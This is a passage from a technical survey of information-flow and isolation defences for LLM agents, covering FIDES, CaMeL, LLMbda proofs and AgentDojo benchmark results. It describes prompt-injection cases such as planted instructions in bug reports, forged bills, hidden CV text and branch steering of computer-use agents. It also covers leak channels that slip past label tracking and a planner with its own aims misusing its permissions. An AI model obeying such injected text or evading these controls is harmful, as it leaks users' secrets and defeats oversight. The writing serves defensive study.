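Relaxing it too far brings back the original weakness. Costa and colleagues' worked examples use a simpler policy that checks only whether the planner chose the action based on trusted inputs. The plan for Bob's document would satisfy that policy even with the attacker's address in the variable, so the document would still go to the attacker even though FIDES had hidden and labelled everything correctly. For this request, the rule about the recipient matters more than which model reads the notes.

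A designer could also have the quarantined model choose the recipient from a list of the user's contacts. With eight contacts, the notes could influence the choice by at most three bits, and the worst outcome would be an email to the wrong contact. Accepting the choice would still be an endorsement, so the designer should be comfortable with any of the eight receiving the document.

### Adoption in products

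Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced FIDES in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The announcement describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. One report contains a planted instruction to open a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. The demonstration turns off the feature that hides untrusted text from the model, so the model reads the instruction and may obey it. If the model opens the file, the file's label makes the conversation private. The comment tool accepts only public material, so even if the model tries to post the secrets, the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

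Developers can forget to add labels. According to the announcement, the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, but according to Microsoft's documentation, it treats that data as untrusted and public. The documented default is safer against injection, but under either default a secret from an unlabelled tool counts as public, so the secrecy check would let it out.

FIDES still appeared to be experimental in November 2026. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the project's notes, lists a new FIDES setting in version 1.26.0, from 13 November, as experimental. The developers were also still fixing the code that enforces FIDES's policies. Version 1.25.0, released the week before, made FIDES block any tool with an invalid policy and fill in hidden values only after the policy check passes. Version 1.26.0 made it handle unlabelled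 messages replayed from earlier in a session more cautiously. The notes don't report any attacks that used these faults, but a sound design did not protect FIDES against them.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second experiment, in GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI. Users have to switch the feature on, and it covers only some tools. GitHub's server for agents can now also supply labels, marking material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. This rule is easy to apply, but an injection that a colleague unknowingly copies into a private repository would count as trusted.

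Labels can also catch honest mistakes. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to answer some email. Priya has sent Alex unreleased sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about sales. Alex is the only person allowed to read both messages, so the agent can't send Marco a reply based on them without approval. A filter for injected instructions wouldn't prevent this leak, because neither message contains any.

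Google has adopted the idea more loosely in its Chrome browser. The planner still reads web pages, which Google says makes it inherently vulnerable to injection. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks the planner's proposed actions. Google Cloud describes the critic as isolated and partly inspired by CaMeL. The separation therefore protects the critic but not the planner. The critic is also a language model, so its approval is a probabilistic control.

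### When the planner itself may be hostile

CaMeL and FIDES get much of their protection from keeping untrusted text away from the planner. This helps less if the planner is itself malicious or badly mistaken. Their policies would still apply, but FIDES treats its models as trusted, and a planner that has read no untrusted text may take consequential actions freely. Two newer designs do not assume that their models can be trusted.

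In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat the main model as a possible attacker. Their system, TACIT, has the agent write programs in Scala 3 and checks each one before it runs. A capability is a value that a program must hold in order to do something, such as write to a particular file. The compiler, which translates the program into runnable form, works out which capabilities each piece of code could use and rejects any code that needs a capability it does not have.

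Secret documents arrive in a wrapper that the agent has no permission to open. The agent can submit a function to transform the contents, but the function may not hold any capabilities, so it can't save, send or display what it reads. The result stays in the wrapper. For example, a function that shortens a contract would compile, but not if it also copied the contract to an ordinary file. This lets a main model in the cloud direct work on contracts it never sees, while a separate model without tools writes the summaries.

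The summarising model must not remember one document when it handles the next, which is the condition Lampson set for confined programs. The compiler can't check this, so the people running the model have to guarantee it. TACIT also limits what the agent can do after planted text influences it, but doesn't prevent the influence itself. For Bob's document, the compiler could check that the code which searches the notes cannot send them anywhere, but not that the address belongs to Bob. The designer might therefore grant a capability that sends email only to approved contacts.

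*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) also allows for a model that might propose any action. It focuses on a practical problem with labels. Restrictions accumulate, so an agent that reads one suspicious page may be unable to do anything important afterwards. APPA lets the agent create a temporary branch, a copy of the conversation, to read the page instead. The branch starts with the same label as the original, because otherwise an agent could remove the restrictions on a secret by copying it into a branch. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the branch can use tools, and a monitor checks each call.

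The agent chooses the form of the answer before the branch reads anything. The answer can include yes/no values, numbers within a set range and choices from a list, but no free text. After the answer passes the check, APPA discards the branch's copy of the conversation. For Bob's request, the branch could read the notes and return one contact and one document from lists the agent already had.

A hijacked branch could still choose the wrong contact. Kravchenko and colleagues state that checking an answer's form doesn't establish that it is true, and the returned value stays untrusted unless the people deploying the system have decided to trust answers of that kind. Discarding the branch also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

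APPA's monitor works out what label a call would produce before allowing it. Checking only the conversation's current label would miss a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, because that label wouldn't yet reflect the ledger. When the monitor blocks a call, it lists the permitted ways to proceed. One is approval from a person, a fixed rule or another model, which applies only to that exact call. A user could approve sending one document to one address without allowing the agent to send anything else.

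| Design | What it trusts | What it hides | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-model pattern | The user's request, the planner and the controller | Untrusted text, from the planner | Any value the quarantined model returns, including a false address |
| CaMeL | The user's request, some tools, the interpreter and the policies | All tool results, from the planner | False values that a policy accepts or the user approves |
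| FIDES | The user's request, the models, the labels and the policies | Data that would restrict the conversation, from the planner | False values in arguments the policy doesn't check, and wrong answers in an accepted format |
| Capability types (TACIT) | The compiler, its library, the runtime and the summarising model | Secret documents, from the main model | Any harmful action within the capabilities granted |
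| APPA | The monitor, the tool descriptions and the registered checks and approvers | What a branch reads, from the main conversation | A false choice from the permitted values, and lasting effects of what the branch did |

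## What has been proved about these agent designs

FIDES comes with a theorem about one fixed agent loop. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and its designers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved a more general security theorem that covers every agent that can be written in the language. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

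### Agents as programs with labelled conversations

In LLMbda, the conversation with the model is part of the program's state, much like a variable. A program can send the model a prompt and run the reply as code. Two other commands isolate one piece of work from another. Forking runs part of the program on a temporary copy of the conversation, then discards the copy and keeps only the resulting value. Clearing empties the conversation. A program that forks, clears the copy and then has the model read a stranger's email recreates Willison's quarantined model. The programmer can do this wherever it is useful, instead of building the whole agent around a fixed pair of models.

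Each value has a label, and so does the conversation. Once a program sends the model a secret, the conversation becomes secret, and so do all the model's later replies. If a reply is code, the code runs under the conversation's label and passes that label on to whatever it computes. A value that comes out of a fork keeps its label, so forking can't turn a secret into public data.

Branches need extra care because they can leak secrets. Suppose a program sends the model a message in a public conversation saying that x is false, then sends a second message saying that x is true only if some secret is true. Anyone who later asks the model for x learns the secret. LLMbda stops the program when it tries to send the second message, because a choice that depends on a secret must not change a public conversation. The theorem has to allow for the fact that stopping also reveals something, since the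 program stops only if the secret is true.

### What the theorem guarantees

Garby and colleagues proved a property called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Probabilistic noninterference, as before, means that changing a protected input doesn't change how likely an observer is to see each outcome. "Termination-insensitive" means that a secret may affect whether a run finishes, but nothing else.

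Let μ and ν be the probabilities of what the observer sees under two different secrets. A run that never ends, or that a policy check stops, has no outcome, so the probabilities may add up to less than 1. The theorem requires a third set of probabilities ω, with a total of at most 1, such that

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q

For example, suppose a program publishes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time under one secret. Under the other secret, it also publishes A 60% of the time but gets stuck whenever it would have published B. The probabilities under the first secret can serve as ω, so the program passes. If the program instead always published B under the second secret, ω would need at least 0.6 for A and 1 for B. These add up to more than 1, so the program would fail.

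Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, and found that this was the wrong definition. In the example, it would compare a 60% chance of A with a 100% chance and reject a program whose only fault is that it sometimes stops. Their final definition also limits the leak. If d(μ) and d(ν) are the chances that a run doesn't finish, then

½ × (sum over all q of |μ(q) − ν(q)|) ≤ (d(μ) + d(ν)) / 2

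The left side measures how easily an observer can tell the two secrets apart. In the example, both sides equal 0.2, so the program leaks as much as the definition allows. If every run finishes, the right side is zero and the observer learns nothing.

The proof uses a second version of the program that skips every computation as soon as its label becomes secret and puts a dummy value in its place. This version behaves the same under both secrets because it never uses them. It also finishes at least as often as the real program, so its outcome probabilities can serve as ω.

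The theorem holds for any model, however capable or hostile, and makes no assumption about how the system turns a reply into code. If a planner has read a secret, any code it writes runs under a secret label, and a tool that checks labels will reject the results. The theorem therefore proves the argument for isolating capable components in the case of programs that call language models.

However, the theorem assumes that each reply depends only on the conversation the model receives and new randomness. A hosted model that kept information from one conversation and used it in another would break this assumption, and clearing the conversation would not erase that information.

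A proof about a language doesn't automatically apply to the software that runs it. Garby and colleagues therefore also proved that their interpreter, the program that calls the model, gives each result with the probability that the theory assigns to it. The proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the model over the network. It also doesn't cover real mail servers and bank accounts, because the theory assumes that every data source is part of the program.

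### Keeping exceptions to one dimension

LLMbda has a command, `endorse`, for treating untrusted data as trusted. For example, if a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, the program can endorse the category so that a strict mail tool accepts it as the subject line of a reply.

Each label is a pair (i, s), where i records trustworthiness and s records secrecy. Endorsing a value changes only i. Garby and colleagues proved that the secrecy guarantee holds after any number of endorsements, whatever an attacker puts in the untrusted inputs. Suppose the assistant endorses Bob's address from the meeting notes, and the address is false. The agent may now write to the attacker, but the document's secrecy label is unchanged, so a mail tool that checks it still won't send the document to an outsider. The theorem also holds with i and s swapped, so a program can release a secret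 without making any untrusted data trusted.

The theorem gives no protection in the dimension where an exception is made. If a user asks the agent to pay whatever bill a file contains, the agent has to trust the file, so it will also pay a forged bill. The planner may also write its own endorsements. In the agent Garby and colleagues built, the planner writes them before the agent reads any outside data, so a stranger can't use that data to prompt an endorsement. But the theorem doesn't prevent the planner from endorsing too much by mistake.

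### Two gaps in CaMeL's tracking

Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to get past CaMeL's label tracking. The first is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described, and it comes from code that doesn't run. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it, so if a secret condition makes the program skip the change, the variable stays public. Fenton published the underlying example in 1974.

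The second gap comes from repeated attempts. When a plan fails, CaMeL asks the planner for another one. The interpreter tracks labels during each attempt, but the loop that starts the next attempt is ordinary code outside the tracker. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, and the next attempt starts without a label recording that dependence. Each attempt can therefore leak one bit, and repeated attempts can leak the whole secret. CaMeL's designers knew that failed attempts could carry data forward, so they censor the error messages, but they have not proved that this is sufficient.

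Both gaps are faults in the tracker, and neither depends on the model being clever. The first comes from how the interpreter handles an ordinary conditional statement, and the second from where the programmers put a loop. Replacing the model with a more obedient one would leave both open. LLMbda's rule for branches closes the first. To close the second, Garby and colleagues had their agent practise in a simulated environment, where the tools return artificial data. The agent sees the real data only after its program works, so its failures during practice can't depend on real secrets.

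CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks each CaMeL plan before it runs and provides a narrower guarantee. It considers every branch and allows each loop to repeat any number of times, so it may reject a safe plan but won't miss a forbidden path within its map. The guarantee applies to one plan at a time.

### FIDES trusts its models

Costa and colleagues deliberately chose a weaker property than noninterference for FIDES. They argue that noninterference would essentially forbid an agent to call any tool with public effects after calling one that may have read a secret. Their property, explicit secrecy, considers one sequence of steps at a time. Let g be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. For any two sets of data d and d′ with the same public part,

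public part of g(d) = public part of g(d′)

This means the steps do not copy secret data into public places. The definition doesn't require the agent to choose the same steps if the secret were different, so Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees which tools the agent called may learn a limited amount about the secret from its decisions. They also assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and they leave out timing and network packet length.

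How much this matters depends on who the adversary is. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the models, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions can be trusted. Their adversary can alter data that the tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls. Under these assumptions, a planner that has seen only trusted text is acting for the user. If it releases a secret, Costa and colleagues say the release "can be assumed to be intentional".

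That assumption fails if the planner has aims of its own, and the rule for consequential actions would not stop such a planner. Costa and colleagues also point out that ordinary errors can have similar effects. The secrecy rule is more reliable here because conventional software carries the labels and checks them. Even a hostile planner couldn't send a labelled document to someone who isn't on the document's list of permitted readers, provided the policy covers the tool the planner uses.

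But such a planner would also choose the steps, and explicit secrecy does not prevent leaks through those choices. By the counting rule for permitted channels, choosing one of eight tools at each of 20 steps could carry up to 60 bits, about three times the information in a six-digit code. This is an upper limit and does not show that any model would leak information this way. Garby and colleagues argue that ignoring such choices is riskiest in systems where data can easily become instructions, which language models make possible. Their theorem covers the choices, but protecting them means stopping more runs.

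### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

LLMbda and FIDES both evaluate an agent by its total leakage. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, from November 2026, instead examines what an injection adds to that leakage. It compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, the software that allows or denies each tool call. The reference agent differs only in that its model never follows instructions in untrusted text.

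A leak here means a pair of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending the agent some input and watching the result. The agent is relatively secure if

every pair of secrets that the attacker can tell apart through the agent, the attacker can also tell apart through the reference agent

The attacker may use different inputs for the two agents. Suppose Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that makes it send the calendar leaks nothing extra, since the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send the code, the assistant fails, because no honest request would have produced the code. Strict noninterference would reject the assistant in both cases.

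The paper gives verdicts on 25 small example agents. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped write the proofs, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked every proof. The agents are simplified models of each defence, not the products themselves.

| Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Two models, no tags | Leaks, because the quarantined model can quote private notes in an answer that the plan then sends |
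| Two models with CaMeL-style tags | Secure whatever the quarantined model does, but also refuses the honest reply. Leaks if the attacker can see refused requests |
| Tagged agent whose plan branches on a quarantined answer | Leaks through the choice of branch |
| Agent that loses its web access when it reads untrusted text | Secure |
| Agent that needs the user's approval to send one message | Leaks, because an injected message can use up the approval |
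| Agent that needs the user's approval of the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can see when each step happens |
| Agent whose untrusted text carries a warning mark | Leaks, unless the model respects the mark |

Tags help, but the tagged agent in the second row is secure only because it sends the attacker nothing. The agent in the third row sends one of two public constants, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Each constant passes the tag check, but the choice between them reveals something about the private notes. This agent still satisfies explicit secrecy, the property that FIDES guarantees. The verdict applies to CaMeL's normal mode. The paper leaves the stricter mode, which also tags control flow, to future work.

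The fourth row is an instance of a general theorem. If, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, then every plan is relatively secure. The agent also loses those tools for legitimate work, so an email assistant could no longer send replies. A monitor that denies every call would also be relatively secure, so designers have to check separately that an agent can still do its job.

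The theorem covers attacks in which each injection causes a single tool call and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover a model that chooses when to obey based on a secret or the monitor's responses. Wittbold and Johnson warned about this kind of reaction, and it matters for capable learners. The verdict on the tagged two-model agent is stronger in this respect, since it allows the quarantined model's answers to depend on everything it receives, including secrets.

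Relative security can also permit a much larger leak than the honest task would cause. Suppose an agent tells anyone who guesses a secret number whether the guess is right. Each honest answer reveals at most one bit. If an injection makes the agent send the number itself, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because an attacker could already tell any two numbers apart by guessing one of them. The paper gives a stricter version of the definition, which this agent does not meet.

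The method needs a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, because otherwise there is no reference agent to compare with. It therefore doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, as in FIDES. It also doesn't cover injections that make an agent do harm without leaking anything, such as by deleting mail.

### Measuring influence inside a model

None of these label systems track what happens inside a call to the model, so one untrusted sentence in a long prompt makes the whole reply untrusted. Looking inside the model doesn't by itself allow a narrower label, because any word in the prompt may slightly influence any word in the reply. A rule that required zero influence would block almost everything. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much each part of the prompt influences the reply.

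A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. GIF defines a passage's influence on the next token Y using small random changes U to the passage's numbers. The influence is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is how much the token reveals about the change. If these changes make no difference to the probabilities of the next token, the influence is zero.

Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues use an approximation. Let τ be the size of the random changes, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on measure how strongly the next token responds to changes in different directions. The score is

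GIF(τ) = ½ × [log(1 + τλ₁) + log(1 + τλ₂) + …]

and the theorem, which Lean has also checked, is that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ approaches 0

Here o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. So for small enough changes, the score understates the influence by at most a negligible amount. The theorem assumes that the model responds smoothly near the prompt, so a straight-line approximation is accurate for small changes.

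In one example, an employer tells an agent to screen job applicants and require five years of relevant experience. An applicant with two years of experience hides text in their CV instructing the agent to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. A policy could flag the recommendation because untrusted text influenced it more than the criteria did.

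The guarantee applies only to small changes around one particular prompt. Even replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" is a jump from one list of numbers to another, and the theorem doesn't limit the effect of that jump. A model that reacts strongly to one rare phrase could get a low score on a prompt that doesn't contain that phrase. GIF may therefore help to find an influential passage, but a low score doesn't prove that a passage is harmless.

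Running GIF adds further uncertainty. It estimates the score by random sampling, and would need about 400 samples to get within 10% with 99% confidence, under the general formula that Štorek and colleagues cite. They assign the trust and secrecy labels by rules of thumb, and a separate component, which can be another language model, decides whether the measured influence breaks the policy. They say the Lean proof confirms the mathematics but does not verify any deployed model.

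### Clocks, hardware, labels and people

None of these theorems covers running time in the real world. LLMbda's theorem compares final results, which don't record how long the run took. The comparison of the 25 agents can measure steps but not seconds. Counting steps revealed the leak in approving exact messages. The theorems also don't model the hardware. Two agents on one machine can affect each other's speed by competing for its processor or memory, and even a perfect label tracker would not detect this.

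The theorems also assume the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. They suggest that a system could mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but warn that relying on such checks can weaken the guarantee. Garby and colleagues rely on the developer to label each source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. If the developer marks an attacker's file as trusted, the agent may follow the file's instructions without violating any theorem.

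The proofs also don't cover what a deceived user does. FIDES normally treats a reply to the user as inconsequential and checks only tool calls. A hijacked summary could claim that an invoice is overdue, and the user might pay it without the agent calling any tool. The proof for exact messages also treats the user's approval as trusted, so if a false summary persuades Alice to approve a harmful message, the monitor will follow its rules and let the agent send it.

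## Benchmark tests of isolated agents

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how much work an agent can still do and whether the labels and policies that people write for it stop real attacks, because a theorem about the agent's design doesn't show either. The published tests of CaMeL, FIDES and the LLMbda agent all use AgentDojo.

### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces: an office suite (email, calendar and files), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. The agent receives a user's request and a set of tools. In one banking task, the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file. To simulate an attack, the benchmark plants an instruction in data that the agent will read during the task, such as an instruction to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

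The version now in use has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. Crossing each task with every goal from the same workplace gives

(40 × 14) + (16 × 9) + (20 × 7) + (21 × 5) = 949 pairs

for the office suite, the bank, the travel agency and Slack. As the breakdown in *SecOPD* (2026) shows, 560 of the 949 pairs come from the office suite, so an average over all pairs mostly describes office work. The first version had only 27 goals and 629 pairs, and its results are not directly comparable with later ones.

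The two main scores are utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, and attack success rate, the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met. Conventional code computes both, mainly by inspecting the simulated workplace after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a planted instruction might fool it too. The scores have to be read together because an agent that does nothing would have a perfect attack success rate of 0%.

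Testers often report utility under attack as well. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a flaw that affects this score. In some pairs of task and attack, the planted text overwrites information the task depends on, such as the contents of a bill, so no agent could complete the task, however well defended.

### FIDES in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no defence. Against FIDES without its policies, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open the hidden data and act on it. With the policies on, no attack succeeded.

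Once the ordinary agent had labels and the same kind of policies, no attack succeeded against it either. The policies provided the security in this test, and hiding data allowed some work that the policies would otherwise have blocked. The percentages below show the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there were no attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
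| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

FIDES scored about 8 points higher than the ordinary agent with policies, and 16 points higher with o1. In the travel tasks, FIDES scored 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which Costa and colleagues attribute to o1 being better at working with hidden variables. Both versions still scored well below the undefended agent in most workplaces.

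The count of zero successful attacks on FIDES excludes three that AgentDojo's own code recorded as successes, all in Slack. Costa and colleagues removed these after inspecting them. They discounted cases where the policy had blocked the call, where the policy allowed the action (such as a Slack message with no link or secret in it), or where the attack only changed some text. That is reasonable, but it means the zero applies only to attacks that the policies forbid. Costa and colleagues also labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. The labels therefore covered every place an attack could come from, so the test did not measure what happens when a developer labels a source wrongly.

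### Two successes in 1,296 runs

Garby and colleagues tested their LLMbda agent only on the banking tasks. They ran all 144 pairs three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded, both on the same pair with GPT-5.2. In that pair, the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a forged bill.

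The planner had endorsed the file's contents so that the payment could go through. When Garby and colleagues stopped the planner from endorsing anything, the attack failed, but the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks, succeeding in 30 of 48 runs instead of 36 with one model and 26 instead of 31 with another. They note that CaMeL's designers had encountered the same payment case and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop.

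They also sorted the 144 pairs by what the attack needs to succeed. In 97 of them, it needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a transfer when the user only asked for a summary of recent spending. Writing the plan before reading the data is generally enough to defeat these attacks. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels and policies, so an overall rate makes the enforcement look more thoroughly tested than it was.

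Two runs of CaMeL without its policies failed even in the easy category. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a program that could carry out instructions for any of the tools. The plan was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but it let whoever had written the file control the agent. A resourceful planner can thus undo the separation while trying to help the user.

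Switching on CaMeL's policy checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished. It also reduced the runs in which the agent completed an honest task from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with a second model. The LLMbda agent, whose checks are always on, completed 36 of 48 with GPT-5.2. The margins of error for these figures are wide, about 19 to 27 percentage points either way, because there were only 16 different tasks, but a fall this large in both models is unlikely to be noise. With the second model, the LLMbda agent completed 31 runs, and 26 when its planner could make no exceptions, compared with CaMeL's 18, so the planner's freedom to make exceptions explains only part of the LLMbda agent's lead.

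### Planning without seeing the screen

Each tool in AgentDojo has a fixed function. By contrast, a computer-use agent works from screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard, so the effect of an action depends on what is on the screen. A click at the same point might log the user in, delete a file or open an advertisement. The agent normally checks the screen after every step to choose the next one. A planner isolated from untrusted material can't look at the screen, because anyone who can put words or pictures there could then give it instructions.

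In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have a planner that does not see the screen write the whole plan in advance, with branches for the screens the agent might meet. While the plan runs, a quarantined vision model describes the current screen. A second quarantined call compares the description with a condition in the plan, for example that a cookie notice is showing, and returns yes or no. The interpreter then takes the matching branch and performs its action.

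This works to the extent that screens are predictable. There are too many possible screens to list, but fewer situations at any one step, such as whether the browser is open, whether a notice is in the way and whether the last click worked. The plans are still far larger than CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches against about 5 and 4. Roughly half the steps are fallbacks that go unused in a given run. Foerster and colleagues also had to instruct the planner in common routines, such as dealing with cookie notices. With a small open model reading the screen, the design solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, while a version without these routines and the yes/no checks solved 11.

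The main comparison uses OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. An undefended agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the tasks that code can check. The isolated design, with the same model reading the screen, solved 62 of those 109 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. With one attempt, which is what the undefended agent had, it solved 31 (28%). The 28% is the fairer measure of how much performance the isolated design kept, because a user can't always try a task five times, particularly one that sends or deletes something. Foerster and colleagues also limited the undefended agent to 15 steps, and its published score with 50 steps is much higher.

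They report that the small open model improved from 24.4% of all tasks to 29.0%, but this figure also compares one attempt with several. On a single attempt, the isolated version solved 51 of the 339 checkable tasks and the undefended version solved 60.

The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of vision model. Three very different vision models scored within about three points of one another on 60 tasks after five attempts. Nine planners were tried on 17 tasks, and GPT-5 completed the most, 12. Weaker planners tended to leave out fallbacks for unexpected screens. Stronger planners have been released since, so utility may have risen.

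A version based on FIDES, which plans one step at a time, did about as well but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times for the version with a complete plan. FIDES would normally hide the yes/no answers from the planner, which then couldn't react to the screen. Foerster and colleagues relaxed this rule so the planner could see the answers, but they capped the number of calls and the number of questions about any one hidden value, because many yes/no answers together can convey much more information than one.

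### False data can still choose the branch

The blind planner can't receive an attacker's instructions, and the agent can't take an action that isn't in the plan. But the attacker can still influence which of the planned actions the agent takes. Suppose the plan includes closing a cookie notice if one appears. If the vision model mistakes an advertisement for a cookie notice, the interpreter takes the approved branch and the agent clicks on the advertisement. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

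The false address in Bob's meeting notes exploited the same gap, but policies help less here. A policy can check whether an email's recipient is on a list of contacts, but it can do little with a click at a pair of coordinates. The click's meaning depends on what is on the screen, and the attacker has deceived the component that interprets the screen.

Foerster and colleagues tried two kinds of cross-check. One compared the vision model's answer with the web page's underlying code, and the other used a second, independent model to look for inconsistencies. They defeated both. Narrow checks missed attacks, and broader ones interrupted too many legitimate tasks. Both kinds of check rely on a model's judgement, so they don't give the kind of guarantee that protects the plan.

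How serious this is depends on the plan. Generic routines that appear in almost every plan are the easiest to exploit. An attacker can misdirect a payment only if the plan already contains one, and may need several deceptions that fit together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* points out that branch steering is compatible with a fixed plan but would violate the noninterference property that Garby and colleagues proved for LLMbda. Under that property, untrusted data may not change what the agent visibly does. A claim that an agent is "secure by design" could mean either that its plan is fixed or that it satisfies noninterference.

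### What a zero means

Tests of isolated agents often end with no successful attacks. Suppose an agent withstands all 949 AgentDojo pairs, and suppose that each attack has the same independent chance p of succeeding. The probability of seeing no successes is

(1 − p)⁹⁴⁹

If p were 0.1%, this would be about 39%, so a clean result would be unsurprising. If p were 0.4%, it would be about 2%. A standard method, the Wilson interval, puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for zero successes in n attempts at

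1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / (949 + 3.84) ≈ 0.004

The test is therefore compatible with any success rate from zero to about 0.4%, or one attack in 250. A rate of 0.4% may be acceptable for an agent that is rarely attacked, but it would let an attacker who can send ten thousand emails expect about 40 successes.

Even this is probably too confident, because the attempts aren't independent. The 949 pairs reuse 97 tasks and 35 goals, usually with the same attack wording. Garby and colleagues allow for repetition in their own results. With two of their models, the LLMbda agent resisted all 141 runs of the harder banking attacks, but these were 47 pairs run three times each. The upper limit on the attack success rate would be 2.7% if the runs were treated as independent, but is 7.6% when only the 47 pairs are counted.

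The interval also doesn't show why the attacks failed. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, no attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 949 cases without isolation, so a zero for an isolated agent using GPT-5.5 would not show whether the isolation worked. Similarly, *aiAuthZ* (2026) found no successful attacks on two undefended 2026 models, each tested on 20 banking pairs. Less capable models can score zero too. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) ran a small local model without a defence, and 25 of 105 attacks succeeded in Slack but none of 560 in the office suite.

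Attacks may also fail because the agent does less work. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence that converts untrusted text into images, recorded no successful attacks under its default instructions. However, the agent had often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete, so some of the attacks may have failed only because it did not act. A result of zero successful attacks is convincing only if, as in the FIDES test, the same attacks succeed reasonably often against an undefended agent and a utility score shows that the defended agent was still working.

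### Attackers who adapt, and components with their own aims

Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that a fixed set of attacks would be inadequate, because it is easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack but fails against the next. They intended others to add attacks written with knowledge of the defence. But most of the results above use the attacks supplied with the benchmark. An attacker who had studied an isolated agent would probably concentrate on supplying false values and influencing which branch the plan takes, rather than on requesting actions the plan can't contain.

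In large red-teaming studies, many people keep adjusting their attacks, and they have so far broken every model tested, including all 13 in the public competition that *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes. These results are about models, so they don't contradict the proofs about isolated designs, but they are a good reason not to count a model's own resistance as part of the isolation.

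Tests that use planted text measure whether an outsider can fool a component that is trying to do its job. They don't measure whether the component is working against the user, so a model could resist every injection attack in AgentDojo and still misuse its permissions for reasons of its own.

Two recent tests come closer. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes a permission system for agents that delegate work, simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The test, run on 609 pairs, therefore measures only the permission checks, not whether the model behaves well. *SPIDES* (2026), a design for agents that use a web browser, assumes that once a model has read anything the attacker controls, the attacker may control its entire output.

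These tests are stricter than planted text, and developers could reasonably make them standard, but they don't reproduce a capable adversary inside the system. The *Bounded Agents* test inserts a call taken from the benchmark's list. A capable adversary could wait for a better moment, respond to a refusal or reach its goal through a series of permitted actions. The test doesn't include the strategies that Wittbold and Johnson worried about.

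### Usefulness against strictness

Girrens and Wang give perhaps the starkest figures for how much isolation can reduce an agent's usefulness. In one configuration of their SPA agent, turning on information-flow control reduced the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero and the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53% to 29%. The security benefit looks small because the benchmark's attacks rarely worked on this agent even without the control. But the control would also apply to attacks that aren't in the benchmark, so its benefit, unlike the measured loss of utility, depends on how good future attackers will be.

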